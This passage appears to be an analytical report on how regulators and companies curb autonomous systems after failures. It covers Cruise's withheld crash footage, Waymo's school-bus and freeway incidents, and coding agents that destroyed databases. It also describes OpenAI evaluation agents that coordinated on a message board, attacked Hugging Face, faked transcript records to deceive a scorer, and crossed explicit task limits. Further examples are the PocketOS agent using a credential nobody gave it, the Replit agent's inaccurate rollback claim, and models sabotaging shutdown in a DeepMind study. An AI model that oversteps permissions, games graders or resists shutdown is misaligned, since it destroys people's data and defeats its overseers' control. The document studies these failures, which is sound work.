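Cruise staff briefed officials the day after the collision. The company later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what its staff had said, and published the firm's report in January 2024. According to Cruise's summary of the findings, staff played or tried to play a 45-second video that included the dragging, but they never mentioned the dragging aloud. Internet problems kept the full video from playing in three of the meetings, according to software engineer Dan Luu's notes on the report.

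Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) describes how some employees knew about the dragging but did not tell the colleagues who had to explain the accident. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with press reports that blamed their car for the accident. They told journalists and officials about the Nissan but left out what their own car did next.

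Quinn Emanuel concluded that nobody at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, uncoordinated processes and an "us versus them" attitude to government. The finding on intent deserves some caution because Cruise was the firm's client, and a later criminal case casts some doubt on it. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to the US Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It paid a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement.

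Two other penalties also concerned reporting. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports. California's utilities commission, which regulates paid rides, settled with Cruise for $112,500. Fortune reported in January 2024 that Cruise had first offered $75,000, when the possible fine was $1.5 million.

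Cruise returned to the road in stages. It sent cars with human drivers to Phoenix in April 2024, began supervised automated driving there in May, and then expanded to Texas. In September it announced a return to the Bay Area, again starting with human drivers. It never regained its California driverless permits. On 10 December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition.

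### The error or the account

The driving error alone could have justified the suspension. Every Cruise car ran the software that made the car pull over after misclassifying an impact, so the same error could have happened anywhere the fleet operated. The DMV was already investigating earlier incidents, and this one was much worse. In its statement, the DMV also treated the cars' performance as a ground separate from anything Cruise said.

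The dates are the first evidence that Cruise's account of the collision mattered more than the collision itself. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the collision, although it considered the suspension urgent. In its suspension order, the department said it received the footage of the dragging only on 13 October, after learning of it from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video on 3 October. Whichever version is right, the DMV acted soon after it came to believe that Cruise had withheld something.

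The penalties support the same conclusion, since each was for what Cruise reported or failed to report and none was for how the car drove. Cruise also moved quickly to fix the fault, recalling 950 cars in November 2023 for a software update that would keep them stationary after a similar crash, yet the permits stayed suspended. The suspension probably began because of the driving error and lasted because of Cruise's account of the crash. Cruise's caution added to the delay, as the company restarted slowly even in states where no regulator had stopped it. GM gave commercial reasons for leaving, but a year without driverless service had made the commercial problems worse.

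A regulator has good reason to treat candour as a separate ground, because it sees very few of a fleet's journeys and depends on the company to report the rest. Suppose an unsafe fleet has a 90% chance of a serious incident in a given year and a safe fleet has almost none. If the company reports every incident, a safe fleet is about ten times as likely as an unsafe one to go a year without a report. If the company has only an even chance of reporting an incident, an unsafe fleet has a 55% chance of a year without a report (10% plus half of 90%), and the ratio falls to about 1.8. A clean record, including one built up on probation, is therefore much weaker evidence of safety when the regulator doesn't trust the company to report incidents.

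The car's cameras recorded the whole incident, and it was Cruise that concealed it. This is a different problem from an agent that hides its own errors.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, made a less serious error many times when its cars illegally passed school buses. US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights with its stop arm extended. In 2025, a Waymo car in Georgia drove around such a bus while students were getting off.

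NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 based on that single report. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents had very likely happened already. Records from the Austin school district in Texas, whose buses carry cameras, supported this. By 20 November the district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week.

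Waymo told the district on 5 November that software updates were in place, but the district counted five more violations after that. On 20 November, the district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. (Community Impact, 2025). Its letter, quoted by Quartz, asked for the pause to last until Waymo had completed "more in-depth software updates". Four days later, in an NHTSA email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to.

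Waymo refused, and the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said the company "did not agree with our risk assessment", according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). Waymo announced a recall instead. It said a 17 November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

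Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 cars, all of which already had the new software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The defect allowed a car that had stopped, or was stopping, for a school bus to set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm. The recall in effect recorded a completed repair. It took no cars off the road and never interrupted Waymo's permission to drive past schools.

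The comparison with human drivers is relevant, because a ban does little for children if the drivers who replace the robotaxis pass buses just as often. But the district had asked for a narrow limit, which covered about a third of the day and would have prevented nearly all encounters with school buses. Waymo would have lost business, since those are also commuting hours, but that loss was small compared with the possible death of a child. Even a low probability that the update had failed would therefore have justified a pause. The district could only request one, because it had no permit to withdraw.

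The update did not solve the problem. Education Week (2026) reported that the district had counted 23 violations when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry on 23 January 2026. Four of those came in the roughly six weeks of classes after the letter, when the earlier rate would have produced nine. That suggests some improvement, though with numbers this small it could be chance. Atlanta's school district also asked Waymo to stay away during school hours.

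At least one of the later violations had a cause that the recall did not address. On the morning of 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, one of them directly behind the Waymo. The software had correctly stopped before the assistant gave the wrong answer, so the remedy was better training for assistants, or a rule that one person's answer cannot override a visible stop arm.

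On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified came after the 17 November 2025 update. Austin had recorded 19 of its first 23 violations by 20 November 2025, so the federal total must include many incidents from later months or other cities. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, The Straits Times reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The claim is encouraging, but a violation can lead to a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches it.

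### Between a warning and a suspension

California adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that let the DMV restrict a driverless service without suspending it, a power the department lacked when it asked Cruise to halve its fleet. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) states that the department may limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operating weather when public safety requires it. It can therefore ban a fleet from one kind of road or from driving in heavy rain.

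The rules also give the DMV better evidence. Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, according to the law firm Covington (2026). Before that, officers had nobody to cite when a car had no driver. Companies must also report system failures, hard braking, immobilised cars and the miles their fleets travel. This lets the DMV compare incidents per mile instead of total incidents, so a large fleet doesn't look worse than a small one simply because it drives more.

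Emergency officials can now declare a temporary zone closed to driverless cars, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. A company that ignores the closure can face restrictions or suspension.

The announcement sets no fixed penalty for a given number of notices, unlike the points system for driving licences. The DMV decides case by case, so it can treat one dangerous act more seriously than ten trivial ones, but a company cannot predict how many errors will lead to the loss of a permission. The rules for gaining permission are more exact. A company must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy ordinary cars.

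### The freeway ban

The DMV restricted Waymo's use of freeways about six months after the company began public freeway rides in November 2025. Waymo's cars had trouble with roadworks soon after the rides began. Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, counted 13 reported incidents in Phoenix and the Bay Area during April and May 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Who decided |
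|---|---|---|
| May | Freeway rides stop | Waymo |
| June | Recall of nearly 3,900 cars | Waymo |
| July | Freeway rides resume | Waymo |
| 11 November | Driverless cars barred from California freeways | DMV |
| November | Freeway rides stop in all other markets | Waymo |

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a stretch of Route 101 near Burlingame that was closed for construction. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). The DMV's ban on Waymo cars using California freeways took effect on 11 November and became public on the 17th. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the ban applies to both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit. In its reported statements,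 the DMV does not cite the regulation behind the ban, but a ban on one type of road matches its new power to limit where cars operate.

Waymo stressed that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. The DMV based its decision on potential harm, noting that the closed zones contained workers, vehicles and equipment. It also considered that the incidents had recurred. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department's spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, said the November incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after similar ones on 18 May. An error that recurs after a fix is stronger evidence than the first occurrence because it also shows that the fix failed.

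Groveman did not explain what the earlier restrictions were. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* describes the pause in May as voluntary. If so, Waymo chose when to end it, and four months later its cars were in construction zones again. Under the November ban, Waymo may not return until it convinces the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

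The ban also addresses a weakness that overall safety scores can hide. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that its crash rate per million miles is falling. But millions of uneventful miles on city streets are weak evidence of how a car will handle roadworks on a freeway, just as thousands of clean file reads are weak evidence of how well a coding agent will merge code. The DMV withdrew only freeway driving, where the weakness was, and left in place the rest of a service that provides over half a million trips a week and that many riders would miss. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo can still drive on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can keep building a record there.

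Cruise lost all its driverless permissions in California after one serious accident, whereas Waymo lost permission to use one type of road after more than a dozen incidents. Waymo reported its defects through recalls, and the DMV has not publicly accused it of withholding anything. That openness explains at most part of the difference, because Waymo's construction-zone errors had injured nobody, and in 2023 the DMV had no formal power to impose a limit like Waymo's.

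Shortly after the ban, Waymo filed two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over officers directing traffic by hand. The second followed a collision involving one of these officers, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo had already sent out an update for that problem but was still working on the freeway one. In late November 2026, Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy* reported that nobody knew when driverless freeway rides would resume.

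## Deleted databases and outages: what Replit, PocketOS and Amazon withdrew

No regulator licenses coding agents, so when one destroys data, its owner, its vendor and the company hosting the data each decide what to change. In three cases from 2025 and 2026, these companies mostly repaired the systems around the agent and said little publicly about the agent's permissions.

### Replit

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs apps from instructions in plain English. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app for SaaStr, his community for people in the software business. The agent could change the code and access the database directly. The development and live versions of the app shared one database, though Lemkin had assumed they were separate.

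After nine days, the agent deleted that database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything. According to SaaStr, the agent ignored eleven warnings in capital letters and ran the destructive commands after some queries came back empty. It then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data himself. The agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may not have known whether a rollback would work. An agent's account of its own errors is also weak evidence.

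Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, NDTV reported. Within days, Replit began giving every app separate development and live databases, and by default limited the agent to the development one. Replit also made projects easier to restore, gave the agent the missing documentation, and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

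When Replit separated the databases, it withdrew a permission from every customer's agent, whatever the agent's record, and announced no conditions for earning it back. The agents kept their permission to change code, which Lemkin's agent had misused by working through the freeze. SaaStr pointed out that the new planning mode still could not truly enforce a freeze.

SaaStr does not say in its account whether it kept using the agent. It advises other companies to use such tools for prototypes and non-critical apps, and to give agents minimal permissions at first and add more as they prove reliable.

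### PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent's instructions included a rule against irreversible commands that the user had not requested, although the rule as the agent later quoted it mentions only commands to the version-control program git.

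The agent encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It had no credential for this, so it searched for one and found a Railway token in an unrelated file. One command then deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that he had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could delete anything.

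The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway eventually recovered all of it.

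Railway already delayed deletions made on its website by 48 hours, but immediately carried out those requested through its programming interface (API). In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explained that the company had now added the delay to the API and extended it to backups. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) gives the incident as the reason for the change.

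Railway already knew about the hazard. On 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS lost its data, another customer's volume was deleted through the API. One of its employees replied in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token has unlimited power. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but he conceded that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and promised to review the page. By his description, the narrower tokens mainly limit which projects a program can reach, so a token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete the live volume.

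Crane demanded that the vendors limit tokens to particular actions, store backups elsewhere, and require confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself. In his post, he announced no new limits on PocketOS's own agent. After the recovery, The Verge wrote in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* that "everyone is vibe coding once again", meaning building software by instructing an AI. This suggests that PocketOS went back to using coding agents, but it doesn't show what the company allowed them to do.

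### Amazon

Amazon's outages are harder to assess because the company disputes what its AI tools had to do with them.

In the first, in December 2025, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro fix a problem by itself, the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter. Kiro's fix was to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption, according to GeekWire's summary of the report. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem.

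An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. Both accounts can be true, since an overly broad role explains how the deletion was possible but not why an agent would choose to delete the environment.

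Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems. The Stack noted that the company did not say who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by agents. Kiro appears to have acted using the engineer's access role, so the rule may limit engineers' agents too.

In March 2026, Amazon's retail site had four severe outages in a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. Citing the Financial Times, Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that an internal document prepared for a meeting initially listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a longer series of incidents, but the reference was removed before the meeting. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

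Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement. In a public statement, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If this is right, withdrawing the tool's permission to act would not have prevented the outage, because the tool only gave advice. Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance.

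Internal documents also describe a temporary "code safety reset" on about 335 critical retail systems, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. The reset resembles probation, but it applies to changes to those systems, whoever makes them, and ends after ninety days rather than after a set amount of error-free work.

Amazon kept using its coding agents. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reported that Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use and were tracking progress closely. In an April 2026 interview, Steve Tarcza, a director in Amazon's retail business, said that a human must approve every change an AI makes and that his team does not use AI for deployments (relayed in Wondrasek, 2026, *Amazon’s Internal Probe*). These permissions are much tighter than those Kiro reportedly had in December,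 but Tarcza may have been speaking only for his part of the company, and the approval rule may be older than the outages.

### What the companies changed

| Incident | Change | Who lost a permission | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The agent works only on the development database by default | Every customer's agent | No end date |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Railway delays deletions through its API by 48 hours | Everyone who uses the API | No end date |
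| Amazon, December 2025 | Peer review for access to live systems | Engineers, and possibly their agents | No end date |
| Amazon, March 2026 | Extra checks on about 335 retail systems (press reports) | Anyone changing those systems | 90 days |
| Amazon, March 2026 | Senior approval for AI-assisted changes (press reports, which Amazon denies) | Junior and mid-level engineers using AI | Not reported |

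Replit's change is the closest to a demotion because it took a permission away from the agent itself, but it also applied to agents that had never made an error. None of the five changes depends on an individual agent's record, so none gives an agent a way to earn anything back.

### The case for repairing the surroundings

A repair protects against errors by any agent, script or tired engineer. Demoting PocketOS's agent would not have protected Railway's other customers, whose agents could have sent the same command the next day. It might not have protected PocketOS either, since a new session with the same model and token on disk could have repeated the error.

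A repair also doesn't require anyone to decide why the agent acted. Railway could add the delay within days, without determining whether the agent had misunderstood the task or disregarded its limits. Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the December outage with the same misconfigured role. If so, narrowing the role was the right remedy regardless of what Kiro did.

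Railway also couldn't single out the agent for demotion. Abdelwahab explained that the request arrived with a valid token and looked the same as one from an automated build script. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point argues that every agent needs its own account, with minimal permissions and its own audit trail. That would make demotion practical, because an agent's own account can lose permissions without affecting anyone else. Cancelling the token that PocketOS's agent found would also have stopped whatever PocketOS used it for.

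### The case for demoting the agent as well

A repair that prevents one kind of harm still leaves an agent able to cause others. Railway's delay does not stop an agent from searching a disk for credentials and using whatever it finds. If PocketOS's agent had found a key to the company's payment system, it might have refunded customers at random, and a hosting company could not have reversed those refunds.

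The delay also covers only the deletion of a whole volume, so it would not help if an agent emptied the tables inside a database and left the volume in place. Somebody must notice a deletion within 48 hours, which is easy for a live booking system but less certain for an archive that people open once a month. Abdelwahab's claim that "this issue can't happen moving forward" is fair only for the command that PocketOS's agent used.

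Peer review is weaker still, because it depends on how carefully people check. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-scanning software. In the survey, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it.

Abdelwahab observes that a person who notices a mistake usually stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse. This is a reason to withdraw permissions quickly, because a delay on one kind of deletion does not prevent other damage by an agent that is still working on the problem it has just created.

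Whether repairing a hazard or demoting an agent prevents more harm depends on whether the host or the agent's owner is choosing. Suppose 1,000 agents use the same host, and each can reach twenty hazards like the delete command that had no delay. Each year, a sound agent has a 0.1% chance of setting off any given hazard, and an unsound agent has a 1% chance. If nearly all the agents are sound, repairing one hazard prevents about one incident a year across the host, while demoting one unsound agent so that it can't reach any of the hazards prevents only 0.2. But for the owner of that unsound agent, the repair prevents 0.01 incidents a year and the demotion prevents 0.2.

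So Railway was right to change its API first, and PocketOS had good reason to do more. It could have let the agent keep editing code in staging, but barred it from reading files outside the project and from contacting the host without approval. It could then have restored those permissions after a set number of tasks in which the agent stopped and asked when a credential failed.

### Scoring the incidents

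Applying the severity-weighted rule from the invented record gives a rough estimate of how much authority each agent would have lost. Under that rule, a customer lockout counted as four units of harm, and an agent lost all authority at five. The weights below are rough judgements on the same scale, and a company could reasonably choose others.

Permanently losing PocketOS's data would count as ten units. Being without it for a few days would count as four, the same as the lockout. Permanently losing the records in SaaStr's app, which was still being built, would count as five, and losing them briefly would count as one. The December outage at Amazon counts as one.

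To estimate potential harm, we also assume that half of all deletions like those at Replit and PocketOS are permanent. For an agent with the Amazon engineer's role, we assume that one in five deletions would hit something as important as PocketOS's database and that the rest would do one unit of harm. Each cell gives the harm and the share of authority that an agent with no earlier errors would keep.

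| Incident | Actual harm, before recovery | Actual harm, after recovery | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | 5 (keeps 0%) | 1 (keeps 80%) | 3 (keeps 40%) |
| PocketOS | 10 (keeps 0%) | 4 (keeps 20%) | 7 (keeps 0%) |
| Amazon, December 2025 | 1 (keeps 80%) | 1 (keeps 80%) | 2.8 (keeps 44%) |

The actual-harm score for Amazon's agent stays the same because nobody reported lost data. For the other two agents, the score depends heavily on when the company calculates it. Replit's agent would go from no authority to 80% as soon as Lemkin found that the rollback worked, even though the agent had told him it wouldn't. Scoring by potential harm avoids rewarding an agent for such luck.

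The result for PocketOS doesn't depend much on the guess that half of such deletions are permanent. If the true share is *q*, the potential harm is 4 + 6*q*, which reaches five when one deletion in six is permanent. For Replit, the potential harm is 1 + 4*q*, so the agent would lose all its authority only if every such deletion were permanent.

Replit and Railway both kept backups, so neither recovery was pure luck. Those backups lower the expected harm from the next deletion, even though neither agent had checked that they would work before deleting anything.

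Railway's repair lowers that harm much further. Suppose PocketOS notices a deletion in time to undo it in 95% of cases, with one unit of harm, and loses the data in the other 5%, with ten units. The potential harm of the same command falls from 7 to 1.45 (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10), and the agent would keep 71% of its authority instead of none, although it is no more reliable than before.

That is a reasonable basis for trusting the agent to delete volumes at Railway, where another error would now do little damage. It is a poor reason to trust it with payments or customer emails, which the repair did not make safer. PocketOS would do better to score each permission by the harm the agent could still do with it. The agent also searched for a credential that nobody had given it, and PocketOS would do better to count that against every permission.

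## The Hugging Face break-in: telling an honest mistake from a warning sign

PocketOS's agent used a credential that nobody had given it and destroyed a database. It may have gone too far in trying to finish a routine task, or training may have left it with a tendency to get round any obstacle. Tighter limits on that agent would deal with the first problem, but the second would be a reason to restrict every copy of the model, because they all share the same weights. In July 2026, OpenAI faced the same question about hundreds of agents that had broken into another company.

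### The incident

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In its test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately and without access to the open internet.

Instead, some of the agents set up a message board. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts about 1,200 agents that used the board between 8 and 13 July. They sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release,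 and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models five days later. In The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, which leaves open what the agents were trying to do.

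### What the investigators concluded

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had the messages from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. Most transcripts were far too long for a person to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

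According to OpenAI's technical report, probing of off-limits systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. Some of this cheating earned a reward, which makes a model more likely to repeat it. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward.

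The two investigations differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. METR had its analysis agents label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about or access to the scorer, the program that would grade their work. The labels also showed that 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or earlier attempts were the main motive for about 30.

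The agents already knew how to work out their flags without using the flaw. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags. They hoped to learn enough about the scorer to make a false solution look genuine. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed just by submitting the flags.

OpenAI's technical report describes the agents more simply as cheating by looking for solutions online, much as Fortune (2026) had in July. But OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is closer to METR's account. It explains that many agents were still attacking days after they had found the right flag because of what they believed about the grader.

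METR's explanation fits better, since agents that already have the answer have less reason to steal it. But the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully, and they believe the two motives were often hard to separate. The difference matters for diagnosis because copying an answer is a shortcut, while faking a solution is an attempt to deceive whoever relies on the test.

### Four causes of a dangerous action

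Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and its classifier tries to block the action in every case. The company's next step should depend on the cause. The last column below gives a reasonable response to each.

| Cause | What happens | Response after the block |
|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | The agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve | Withdraw the permission it overstepped, state the limit and test whether the agent keeps to it |
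| Honest mistake | The agent misjudges what its action will affect, for example by taking a shared system for a test system | Supply the missing fact or repair the surroundings, then restore the permission |
| Injected instructions | Text planted in a file or web page redirects the agent | End the session, remove the text and check other sessions that read it |
| Misaligned model | The agent pursues a goal of its own | Revoke the permissions of every copy of that model version |

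Overeagerness is the hardest to classify. An agent that reads too much into a vague request has made something close to an honest mistake. If it regularly exceeds its limits, though, its errors are a warning sign because they reflect a lasting disposition. Before the break-in, Anthropic wrote that it was not seeing misaligned models in practice.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face do not fit neatly into any one row. They started with an assigned task, and many cheated because it was impossible. Some then followed instructions from other agents, which resembles injection. One hesitated to harm real infrastructure until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others knowingly risked failing their own task to gather information for the group, which is hard to explain as excessive zeal for that task.

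### Errors that return after a correction

OpenAI found part of the problem before the attack. On 5 and 6 July, its staff repaired a compromised internal service. The repair also erased an earlier message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new board.

Nobody had corrected the agents, so this does not show defiance. They were new sessions, and the repair had closed a security hole without giving them any information. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the repair did not know that the board existed. The quick return shows that the repair did not remove the cause, so the cause probably lay in the model or the impossible tasks. The return does not show how the agents would have responded to a clear prohibition.

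To learn whether an error reflects a lasting tendency, an owner has to put the correction in the agent's instructions and then recreate the situation that led to the error. If the PocketOS agent had been told to stop whenever a credential failed, and then searched for another anyway, that would be strong evidence of a lasting tendency. A month without a repeat would mean little if no credential had failed in that time.

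### Crossing an explicit limit

An agent that knowingly crosses a limit has not misunderstood it. ExploitGym's instructions limited agents to the intended flaw. METR checked between 10 and 30 transcripts and found that agents often described their own or others' actions as unintended. It found none that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it".

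This makes an honest mistake unlikely, but it does not show whether the agent was overeager or had a goal of its own. Anthropic describes an agent that, after its deployment failed a safety check, tried again with an option that skipped the check. It ignored a refusal in order to finish the user's task.

The agents also respected some limits. One agent could use a stolen email account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It first asked on the message board, where another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and it sent nothing. But the agents gave more weight to one another's objections than to the boundaries of the task, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on written instructions.

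### Concealment

Agents in the break-in put considerable effort into falsifying their records. METR found that at least 20% showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 50% did under looser criteria. In 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents successfully faked a command or its output, though every case METR found was a small test.

The agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. They also frequently planned how to get past automated security checks. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents were hiding their actions from humans. In one of the clearest cases, an agent described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as temporary diagnostics. OpenAI also found little evidence that agents tried to deceive human reviewers. However, no agent tried to alert a human to the attack, and only three to six considered reporting such behaviour.

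Deceiving a scorer is less alarming than deceiving a supervisor, but that is little reassurance to a company that uses software to supervise its agents. Claude Code's classifier is also an automated check, and an agent that learned to falsify the record the classifier reads could keep permissions it should lose.

A false statement is evidence of concealment only if the agent had the facts. Replit's agent lacked the documentation on backups, so it may have been wrong about the rollback by mistake. Cruise, however, had video showing the dragging and didn't mention the dragging in its account.

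An invented example shows how much concealment can reveal. Suppose that 2% of agents involved in a certain kind of incident have a lasting bad disposition. These agents conceal what they did in 40% of cases, and honest agents do so in 1%. Then

P(bad | concealment) = (0.02 × 0.40) / (0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.0080 / 0.0178 ≈ 45%.

Out of 10,000 incidents, 200 involve a bad agent and 9,800 involve an honest one. The bad agents conceal 80 of their incidents and the honest agents conceal 98, so bad agents account for 80 of the 178 concealed incidents.

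As with the misdirected deletions, the amount of harm may be no help in telling the two kinds of agent apart. If both kinds destroy data in 30% of incidents, the bad ones account for 60 of the 3,000 harmful cases, which is still 2%. Under the thresholds used earlier for the coding agent, the agent would lose its permissions to merge and deploy at a probability of 45%, but could still edit.

That result depends heavily on how often honest agents conceal things. If training has taught them to please automated graders, the figure might be 5% instead of 1%, and concealment would raise the probability of a bad disposition only to 14%. Finding no concealment lowers the probability only from 2% to 1.2%, because most bad agents in this example do not conceal their actions.

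### Clearer instructions

If an agent stops misbehaving once its instructions are clear, ambiguity was probably part of the cause. Palisade Research had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown command to finish a task, which might suggest a drive to survive. In July 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested whether clearer instructions would stop this behavior, in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*.

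In the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro requested maths problems one at a time. When it requested the third, a message warned that the next request would shut down its machine. Complying meant losing the chance to submit its answers. The researchers counted an episode as compliant only if the model made the next request immediately, so saving its work first counted as a failure.

| Instructions or situation | Episodes | Complied |
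|---|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 1,000 | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 1,000 | 84% |
| Told that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 1,000 | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 1,000 | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 1,000 | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the clarified instructions, in 500 episodes. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models had been unsure which instruction took priority. Some apparent resistance was a simpler misunderstanding. Gemini sometimes stopped making requests because it believed this was how to accept the shutdown, and the clarified instructions corrected that too.

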